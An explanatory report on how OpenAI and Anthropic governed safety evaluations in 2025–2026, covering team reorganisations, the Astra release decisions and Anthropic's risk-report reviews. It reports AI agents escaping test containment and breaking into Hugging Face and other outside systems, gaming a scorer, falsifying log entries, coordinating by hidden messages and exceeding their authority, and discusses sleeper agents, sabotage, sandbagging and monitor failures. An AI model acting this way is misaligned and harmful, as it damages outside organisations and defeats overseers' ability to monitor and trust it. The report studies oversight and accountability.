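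By April 2025, OpenAI's framework no longer mentioned the Preparedness team. OpenAI still promised that the evaluations would happen and that the results would reach the Safety Advisory Group, but it did not say who would do the work. The company could therefore split up the team in 2026 without breaking a published commitment. Google made a similar change in September 2025, when it removed the names of its review councils from its framework.

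### The reorganisation of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams into its research organisation, under a vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left the company at the same time. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of the month. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run the team, moved to a job studying the implications of self-improving AI systems.

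OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining. It was preparing to go public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on side projects and focus on ChatGPT. Other articles soon repeated the Financial Times report, including *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026), so they do not confirm it independently.

On 18 August OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web published this reply.

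Neither side disputes that OpenAI has divided the work by subject and given it to senior staff in existing teams, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree largely about whether those people still form a team. OpenAI's description is reasonable if they meet every week, share tools and answer to Jain for all their work. If they spend most of their time on other duties in separate groups, the Financial Times was right to say that the team no longer existed. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many people test models for these dangers full-time and who can reassign them.

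Under either description, the episode is weak evidence about whether the unit was independent. Its leader changed jobs and its work moved elsewhere at the end of a month in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Even an independent unit might have needed reform after such a failure. But the framework did not require the board to approve the change or the Safety Advisory Group to advise on it.

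### Beside the engineers or in one team

There is a good case for dividing the work. The Next Web points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, since its members are not the closest to the models. A cybersecurity specialist who works alongside the engineers may notice a jump in a model's hacking ability halfway through training, when tighter security is still easy to arrange. Biological and cyber risks also require different tests, and a manager who understood one field might not be able to judge work in the other.

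The old arrangement, with a single team in charge of the whole subject, had also failed to prevent a serious mistake. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The Preparedness team still existed then. Monitoring may have been another team's job, but assessing what models can do was one of Preparedness's main purposes.

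The argument against dividing the work by subject is that some dangers come from a combination of capabilities. In the framework's example, a model that is very good at cyberattacks and can also pursue a task for a long time without direction might get around the controls that OpenAI uses to restrict and monitor its models. The company could then lose track of every other risk, including the biological ones. A cyber leader might measure the model's hacking ability accurately but assume that somebody else was studying how long it could work alone.

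OpenAI said in its statement that the three subjects in which the framework sets thresholds had leaders, but did not identify those leaders. It did not mention the "Research Categories", which include long-range autonomy, attempts by a model to undermine its safeguards, and sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI may well have people working on all of these. But sandbagging could make the results wrong in all three subjects at once, and a central team is most useful for that kind of problem.

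A central team can also compare the quality of tests across subjects. If outside experts worked on its biology tests for several weeks while its cyber tests ran automatically over a weekend, one manager could see the difference and reassign staff. Three leaders in separate groups are more likely to defend their own staff, and none of them has to explain why another subject's tests are weak.

Jain and the Safety Advisory Group still receive results from every subject, so they can consider them together. But if none of the subject leaders tests a combination of abilities, it will not appear in any report, and a committee of busy executives may not think to ask for it. OpenAI could reduce this danger and keep most of the benefit of the new arrangement by adding a small central group that tested combinations and had the right to order more work from the subject leaders.

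### The Astra decisions

A difficult case arose within days of the new arrangement. In early August, OpenAI's evaluations of an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, showed large advances in programming and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

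OpenAI announced the finding the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI gave safety research priority in the move. It estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and acknowledged great cost and delay to its research.

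OpenAI said in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that further tests had convinced it that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It also set out the safeguards that a model at this level would need. The Critical rating changed the conditions of Astra's release but did not prevent it, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, at first to a limited set of organisations.

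Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. In its November post, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

These decisions are good evidence that test results influenced the company. A finding one evening changed what researchers could do the next day, at considerable expense, even though OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep going. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the more impressive of the two because it stopped a product OpenAI had meant to sell within weeks. If executives had regarded evaluations as a formality, they would probably have released the model with a warning.

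It is harder to tell whose influence this was, because OpenAI's two August posts mention neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the person who made the decisions. The group may have recommended the restrictions and Altman may have agreed. He may instead have acted before the group could meet, as Appendix B allows. The group may also have asked for a complete halt and got a partial one.

Under the framework's rule for Critical models, OpenAI might have had to halt work on Astra completely. Some work continued in August because it met the new, stricter requirements. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, or that those requirements already provided the safeguards the rule required. A strict reader could answer that a company unable to rule out the threshold should act as though the model had crossed it. OpenAI addressed neither point in its August posts, so outsiders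 do not know whether anyone in the company made the stricter argument.

The attack on Hugging Face also makes the evidence harder to interpret. On 18 August OpenAI cited both that incident and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. Executives who had just dealt with a public failure and faced questions from politicians were likely to take a warning about cyberattacks seriously, whichever unit it came from, and might have given the same warning less weight a year earlier.

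For the same reason, the decisions are weak evidence on whether OpenAI was right to divide the Preparedness team's work. The reorganisation was only days old when the Astra results came in, so the evaluators probably still used the old arrangement's methods. Cyberattack is also a single subject with its own leader, where the new arrangement should work best. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra are a little more informative. A model that exceeds its authority could cause trouble in any subject, and OpenAI still noticed the problem and acted on it. This is evidence against the worst fear about the reorganisation, that nobody would look for dangers outside the three main subjects. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI showed that the divided teams had found the problem, because a separate group working on model behaviour might have found it under either arrangement.

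### Why the decisions do not show independence

A unit's independence matters most when it disagrees with the people who control it. In the Astra decisions, OpenAI's leaders accepted the findings and acted on them, so the decisions don't show how independent the evaluators were. A unit fully protected by the board could have produced the same results, as could one that depended on Altman for everything, if he was already worried about the model.

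More decisions of this kind would not help much, because the public mostly sees the cases in which leadership agreed. If the Safety Advisory Group advised against a launch and Altman went ahead, OpenAI's product announcement would not have to mention the advice. The informative cases are those in which the group objected and leadership wanted to proceed. Outsiders would want to know who prevailed, whether the board committee heard about the disagreement, and whether leadership reappointed the members who had objected. OpenAI should already have some of this information, since the framework requires it to document the group's decisions and reasons.

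California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company put growth ahead of safety and failed to follow its own internal policies. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied, in a statement published in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The state complains that its subpoenas have so far produced mainly public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case continues, the state's lawyers could ask for the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and leadership's written replies, which would be better evidence than a press statement from either side.

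OpenAI has also begun to admit outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which test or study AI models. Their staff will get access to unreleased models, training data, source code and OpenAI's researchers, as each assessment requires. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge in September to admit evaluators with the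 same access as employees.

Even with these limits, Apollo has a clearer right to publish than the Safety Advisory Group does, and OpenAI does not appoint Apollo's staff. But the four assessments cover the models, their training and the safeguards around them, and none, as ITPro describes the plans, examines how OpenAI's leaders respond to internal advice. An assessor could examine this with fairly little technical work by comparing each of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations since April 2025 with what the chief executive did.

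## The 2026 incidents in which safety tests themselves caused harm

Evaluation teams often run a model without the safeguards in the customer version to find out the most it can do. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models being tested had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The tests had caused the kind of harm they were meant to measure, so the evaluation teams' work also needed oversight.

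A developer has to decide how securely to contain a model before testing shows what the model can do. If the same company estimates the model's abilities, builds the containment and decides whether an alarm matters, one low estimate can lead it to build weak containment and dismiss a serious alarm. The table uses the companies' own dates.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's cases |
|---|---|---|
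| Who ran the test | OpenAI, on its own systems | Anthropic, in environments that the contractor Irregular built |
| Who was watching | Security software and on-call responders | Apparently nobody live; Anthropic usually reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards |
| Time unnoticed | 11 days from the agents' reaching the internet on 8 July | About three months for an April case; about seven for one in January |
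| Who found it | Hugging Face found the break-in; OpenAI linked it to its models on 20 July | Anthropic, on 24 July and in August |
| Who investigated | OpenAI, with outside advisers; METR and Redwood Research separately | Anthropic and Irregular; METR has agreed to investigate |
| When the public heard | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 30 July; September for the January case |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

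OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents being tested exploited flaws in software on OpenAI's network to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

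OpenAI had several warnings before then. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents in training leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service. They took the service offline and blocked the routes they had found. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

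OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In June the responders had an excuse, since scanning a network is roughly what a model is expected to do in a hacking test. By 5 July they knew that agents had taken over a working part of OpenAI's infrastructure, but the company still restarted its tests within two days.

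Incident responders handled the alerts, so OpenAI apparently had a check separate from the evaluators. But OpenAI does not say whether the responders could have stopped the test over the evaluators' objections. It now plans to clarify who may pause or end such work, which suggests that this was unclear in June. Information also failed to reach the leaders responsible for incident response. A team had noticed the agents' messages in May, but in early July those leaders still did not understand how much the agents were communicating.

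Hugging Face detected the attack first. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and that the company had told law enforcement, though it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led responders to begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack.

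OpenAI therefore caught its agents because they went on to attack OpenAI. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of their actions from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI investigated with help from advisers including CrowdStrike, a security company. It also let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigate for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's. They took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment, but it gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis.

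OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, with the models' written reasoning, and the main collection of messages between agents. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask staff for each new set of data.

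With this access, Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The outsiders concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. If the outsiders are right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the motive.

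The two reports also differ on how far the records can be trusted. OpenAI wrote that no tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs. The falsifications found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones, which matters to any oversight unit that judges a model by its transcripts.

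The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They checked what they could by hand but could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI's agreement with the outside reviewers limited them to seven questions about the models and their behaviour. It excluded oversight, the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the reviewers' text, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The public therefore has good outside evidence about what the agents did in July, but only OpenAI's account of why a person let the test continue in June.

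The Decoder reports that METR wants later investigations to go further, with outsiders tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### Anthropic's evaluations

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own past test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test environments connected. One model got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application,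 then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked the connection before the tests or read the records more closely afterwards, but neither noticed the error. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything either. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the break-ins might have stayed hidden much longer. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the first day it began looking, found the three cases on the second, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July.

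Anthropic's search had missed a set of transcripts, which its staff found in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The set included a fourth break-in, from January. Staff then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The prospect of an outside investigation had already led Anthropic to improve its own. Irregular had built the environments for all four cases, so the same kind of error recurred for months without either company catching it.

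Anthropic also changed its explanation in September. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. Staff later replayed parts of the malicious-package case with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what a model said it believed. The July account suited Anthropic's commercial interests better, but haste explains the mistake at least as well as self-interest, and Anthropic published the correction itself.

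Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than the one for the OpenAI investigation. It gives METR an initial eight weeks, provides transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

An independent tester can have the same kind of accident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the malicious package, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. In that case, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

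### Pauses

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, but on 18 August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

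Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, when the company published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but staff still had to review some environments by hand.

The pauses, like the restrictions on Astra, were a real sacrifice, but each company set its own conditions for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met them. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called OpenAI's pause a positive sign and argued that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios pointed out that nothing guarantees developers will take that time.

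A pause also requires someone to notice the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the day the company linked its agents to the attack, describes an earlier success. Staff using a long-running model saw failures that its pre-release tests had not covered. The company suspended access and added new tests and monitoring before restoring access to a limited group.

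### Monitoring and staff

Before July, OpenAI monitored models' reasoning mainly in coding agents that its employees used, and less in research. For models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, it now monitors all training and testing that involves tools, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, it expects them to pause the work. This reverses the default in the June test, which continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it.

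According to OpenAI's August report, staff decided whether to pause, although Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic. At the time, OpenAI was still building a way to end tests when nobody answered an alert. Anthropic's new filter leaves less to human judgment, blocking a suspected escape before the action runs, ending the task and then alerting a person.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the claim already knowing what to look for. Anthropic's live filters reliably caught behaviour like that in its incidents, but its new monitors, which read transcripts afterwards, missed the malicious package because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

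People can also dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes treated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake in June. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which should help more than adding warnings would.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported this alongside the company's response to the incidents, but the move was part of an effort that began in April. Each team had to meet strict security criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those involving outside partners.

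### Checks before a test or training run

When outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to verify the containment before every evaluation, monitor the run live and end it if the model goes beyond its permitted targets. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI's experience supports that last request. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A reviewer of the test's design could have removed much of the agents' reason to cheat without any knowledge of network security.

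OpenAI has added its own compulsory check, evaluating whether Astra behaved as intended before allowing its wider use inside the company. OpenAI's September proposal would extend safety cases to training, which could give reviewers specific claims to challenge before a run continues. If OpenAI had stated in writing in June that its agents could not take over shared software, the responders' discovery on 5 July would have disproved the claim, and anyone who wanted to restart the tests two days later would have had to write a new argument.

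## Anthropic's internal reviewers, Responsible Scaling Officer and trust

Anthropic has published written arguments about the danger from its models since 2025, and its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for flaws in them. METR, an outside organization, has reviewed several of the same arguments, which allows a rough comparison of internal and external review. Neither reviewer can stop a release. That decision belongs to the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Above them are the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a growing say in who the directors are.

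### The Alignment Stress-Testing team

Anthropic's frontier safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version adopted in October 2024, staff wrote a capabilities report after each round of tests, and a safeguards report if the results showed that protective measures were needed. Anthropic promised to ask internal teams for feedback on these reports before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided what to do with the model. In a talk called *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the head of the Alignment Stress-Testing team said that this review was one of the team's core responsibilities. The people who run the tests and build the safeguards are the first line of defence, and the team is a "second line of defense" that looks for flaws in their work.

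This is close to what "second line" means in the three lines model, so the team is part of management. It also holds its position by custom. In the rules on risk reports in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises "comprehensive internal feedback" but doesn't name a team to give it, so it could hand the job to somebody else without changing the policy, much as OpenAI could split up the Preparedness team.

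The team also does research on "model organisms", which are AI models given a deliberate fault, such as a tendency to deceive their developers. The team studies how bad the fault is and whether it can be removed, much as biologists study a disease in mice. In its best-known experiment, on "sleeper agents", the team trained models to insert security flaws into code when the prompt indicated that it was the following year. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

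The team's research complements its review work. Somebody who has built a deceptive model has a good idea of which tests it would pass, and published research gives the team a reputation outside the company. But combining the two jobs also creates a risk of self-review, because Anthropic's case for a model's safety may rest partly on experiments with model organisms, the team's own speciality.

### The pilot sabotage risk report

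In October 2025 Anthropic published a complete argument about the risk of sabotage by one of its models, together with two reviews of it. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by tampering with safety experiments or copying itself out of the company's systems. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review, and METR wrote the other.

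The report was a practice exercise, since Anthropic's policy would require such an argument only for more capable models. Opus 4 had already come out in May, so no launch depended on the result and nobody had much commercial reason to pressure either reviewer. Bowman (2025) said in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the exercise took about six months, most of it spent learning from hundreds of people how the company would notice and respond if a model misbehaved.

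| | Alignment Stress-Testing team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to Anthropic | Employees | Non-profit with no financial relationship, bound by a non-disclosure agreement |
| Documents | The same information as the authors, according to Bowman | The unredacted report, the draft internal review, sample test data and internal evidence about Opus 4's abilities |
| Ways of checking | Checked facts and reanalysed many of the results | Written questions, a checklist of assumptions, calls with staff and one formal employee interview |
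| Objections | Some of the framing, and some of the argument and evidence | Three significant and nine minor issues in the final version |
| Verdict on the risk | Agreed with the authors | Agreed with the authors |

METR had to negotiate for much of what the internal team already had. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process. On 20 August Anthropic shared a draft with a small group at METR, who could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a joint chat channel. METR then sent a list of assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. For instance, Anthropic had to say whether it had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, and whether it had penalised the model for mentioning deception in its written reasoning.

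To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The review therefore depended a good deal on Anthropic's honesty. A company that wanted to mislead METR probably could have, though it would have had more trouble misleading its own technical staff.

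### What the reviewers changed

METR sorted its objections by severity. A critical issue would probably change the report's conclusion, a significant one would cast real doubt on a claim, and a minor one would do neither. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After revisions, it listed no critical issues, 3 significant ones and 9 minor ones, some of them new.

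METR's most important objection concerned the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its intentions during a complex task, so a plan for sabotage would show up in that text. METR replied that the model might act on a bad intention as if by instinct, without writing it down. Similarly, the model might recognise that it was being tested and behave well without mentioning the test. METR also complained that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data. METR still agreed with the conclusion, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

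The clearest change came from a follow-up question. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. This mattered because a model that is penalized for writing down a harmful thought may learn only to leave it out. Anthropic revised parts of the report and wrote that it had moved away from this kind of pressure in newer models (Anthropic, 2025). It attributed its first answer to internal miscommunication that METR's questions had exposed.

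METR also asked about redactions. The authors had removed an estimate of how much Opus 4 had improved on earlier models. At METR's suggestion, they told readers what kind of information they had withheld and that METR had seen it. METR considered the remaining redactions reasonable. Anthropic had the right to check METR's review for confidential material before publication, but made no changes.

Bowman and colleagues credit both teams with helping them rethink how sabotage might happen and change how Anthropic trains its models. They write that they do not endorse every concern in the two reviews, and that more time might have settled some disagreements. METR's final list includes examples of arguments that Bowman and colleagues kept. They still treat the model's weakness to simple jailbreaks as a sign that it could not carry out a complex plan, although METR considered the two almost unrelated.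 They also still claim that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, whereas METR thought such a model might want to avoid attention until a better opportunity came.

### Two reviewers who agreed

The two endorsements would be stronger evidence that their shared verdict was right if the reviewers had worked separately. METR had a draft of the internal review while it was working on its own review, and both teams spent weeks exchanging revisions with the authors.

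Opus 4 was also an easy case. If almost any competent reader would have agreed that the model was too weak to be very dangerous, an internal team that always approved its colleagues' work would have reached the same conclusion as an honest one.

The comparison gives some reason to have an outside reviewer. The internal team had more information and could get it more easily, but METR's question exposed the error about training. Employees may not think to question something that everyone around them takes for granted, whereas an outsider has to ask about it in writing, and then somebody has to look it up. This is only one example, though, and it could make the internal team look worse than it is. An employee who notices a mistake in a draft can ask the author to fix it, and the mistake will never appear in a published review.

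The internal team's main advantage is timing, because its feedback on capabilities reports is supposed to reach the chief executive before he decides. METR's review of the pilot came out five months after Opus 4, too late to affect its release.

### Reviews in 2026

After a trial run, Anthropic made sabotage reports a regular practice in 2026. Its policy required an argument about sabotage once a model passed a certain threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but said this was becoming hard to establish without subjective judgments. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

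METR (2026) reviewed that report twice, first the version of 11 February and then a revised text it received on 3 March. It published both reviews with an appendix on the differences between them. This improved on the pilot, because readers could see how METR's opinion had changed instead of relying mostly on a count of the issues. In its second review, METR (2026) reported that it had seen a draft of the internal team's review and five passages missing from the public version, and that Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions.

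After that, the outside reviews became narrower. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, replaced the separate sabotage reports with broader Risk Reports, which Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers one section of the first Risk Report, and METR again had a draft internal review when it made its assessment. For its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the redacted text to the Stress-Testing team and promised it to "some external reviewers", whom it did not name.

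Outside reviewers have gained some freedom to publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several companies, none of which had the right to approve it, although some had that right in earlier arrangements. METR acknowledges that it did not design this pilot to provide robust accountability.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) welcomes how much Anthropic discloses in its 186-page August 2026 report, including some embarrassing material. One problem thezvi discusses is that Anthropic had exposed models' reasoning to grading during training "quite a lot". METR's question had revealed a similar problem a year earlier, so the 2025 correction does not seem to have fixed the problem.

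The August report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. According to thezvi, Claude objected that the company might have been too quick to dismiss the worry that developers who know what their tests will measure tend to train towards it. The criticism is sensible, and a model can check a long document far faster than a person can, but Claude can't be an independent reviewer of an argument that Claude is safe. If it were secretly hostile, its review would be one of the first things it had reason to falsify.

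After the pilot, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, because a company's claim to have found nothing worrying is convincing only if it has searched hard. That advice looks better in hindsight, because Anthropic was slow to find its models' break-ins. thezvi cites the months of unnoticed internet access as a reason to doubt the August report's claim that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour.

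### Whether the team would question the company's strategy

One objection to relying on an internal team is that people who join Anthropic have usually accepted its central bet, that the world is safer with a careful developer among the leaders in AI. Even good reviewers may therefore challenge every argument about a particular model without asking whether the company should be building such models at all.

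The pilot report gives the objection some support. It listed leaks that damage Anthropic as one of nine routes to catastrophe, which makes sense only if Anthropic's success makes catastrophe less likely. But METR also accepted that part of the report without objection. Both teams were asked to judge whether the report's argument was coherent, and reviewers doing that tend to accept the premises, whoever employs them. The August 2026 report no longer lists such leaks as a route to catastrophe.

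Anthropic now promises to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. In the February 2026 report, this overall assessment took up less than a page, after about ninety pages of detail.

The team's head gave a partial reply in the talk, saying that the research on model organisms would be useful even if nobody ever found a convincing argument that very advanced AI was safe. In that case, Anthropic would need concrete evidence of danger to persuade people that a pause or another drastic step was worthwhile. The team is preparing for this possibility, so it has not ruled out that the strategy will fail. The sleeper agents experiment, which exposed a weakness in standard safety training, also suggests that the team will publish uncomfortable results.

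This reply is only partly convincing. Proving that a training method fails is different from telling the chief executive to cancel a model, and the team's work on the pilot doesn't show whether it would do the second. But it may be a mistake to expect this of the team. Colleagues would soon stop listening to reviewers who questioned in every report whether the company should exist. The directors and the trust are better placed to ask that question, provided they hear what the reviewers think.

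### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. Under version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also decides what the policy means where it is unclear, proposes changes to it, and receives reports of violations.

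| Decision | Who makes it | Role of the board and the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a Risk Report is adequate and what to do with the models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both get the decision, the report and the internal feedback afterwards |
| The same, if the case depends heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both must also approve |
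| Changes to the policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | The board consults the trust |
| Which outsiders review a Risk Report | Anthropic | Anthropic consults the board; the trust must approve |

The officer has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because a Risk Report needs approval from both the officer and the chief executive. On paper, this is close to a veto. But Anthropic's rules do not cover what happens if the two disagree, or who appoints the officer and can dismiss them. If the chief executive could easily replace the officer, the officer would find it harder to refuse approval.

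Anthropic has given the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to co-founders. Jared Kaplan, who is also the chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish in October 2024. The 2026 governance rules do not name the holder. A founder understands the models and would be hard for a chief executive to ignore and awkward to remove. But a chief science officer also has a large stake in the research that the policy is meant to restrain, which puts the same executive in both the first and second of the three lines.

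The officer's many duties make this worse. An officer may approve a release based on one reading of the policy, then receive a complaint that the reading was wrong. Anthropic has partly addressed this by letting employees complain to other people, but the officer still normally decides what the rules mean.

Anthropic's arrangement compares well with OpenAI's in one respect, because the internal reviewers' feedback goes to the board and the trust along with the report. Directors can therefore read the criticism in writing instead of relying on an executive's summary. Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, which would make it hard to misdescribe the reviewers' concerns. The weakness is again timing, since directors and trustees ordinarily receive the report and feedback only after the decision.

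### The end of the pledge to pause

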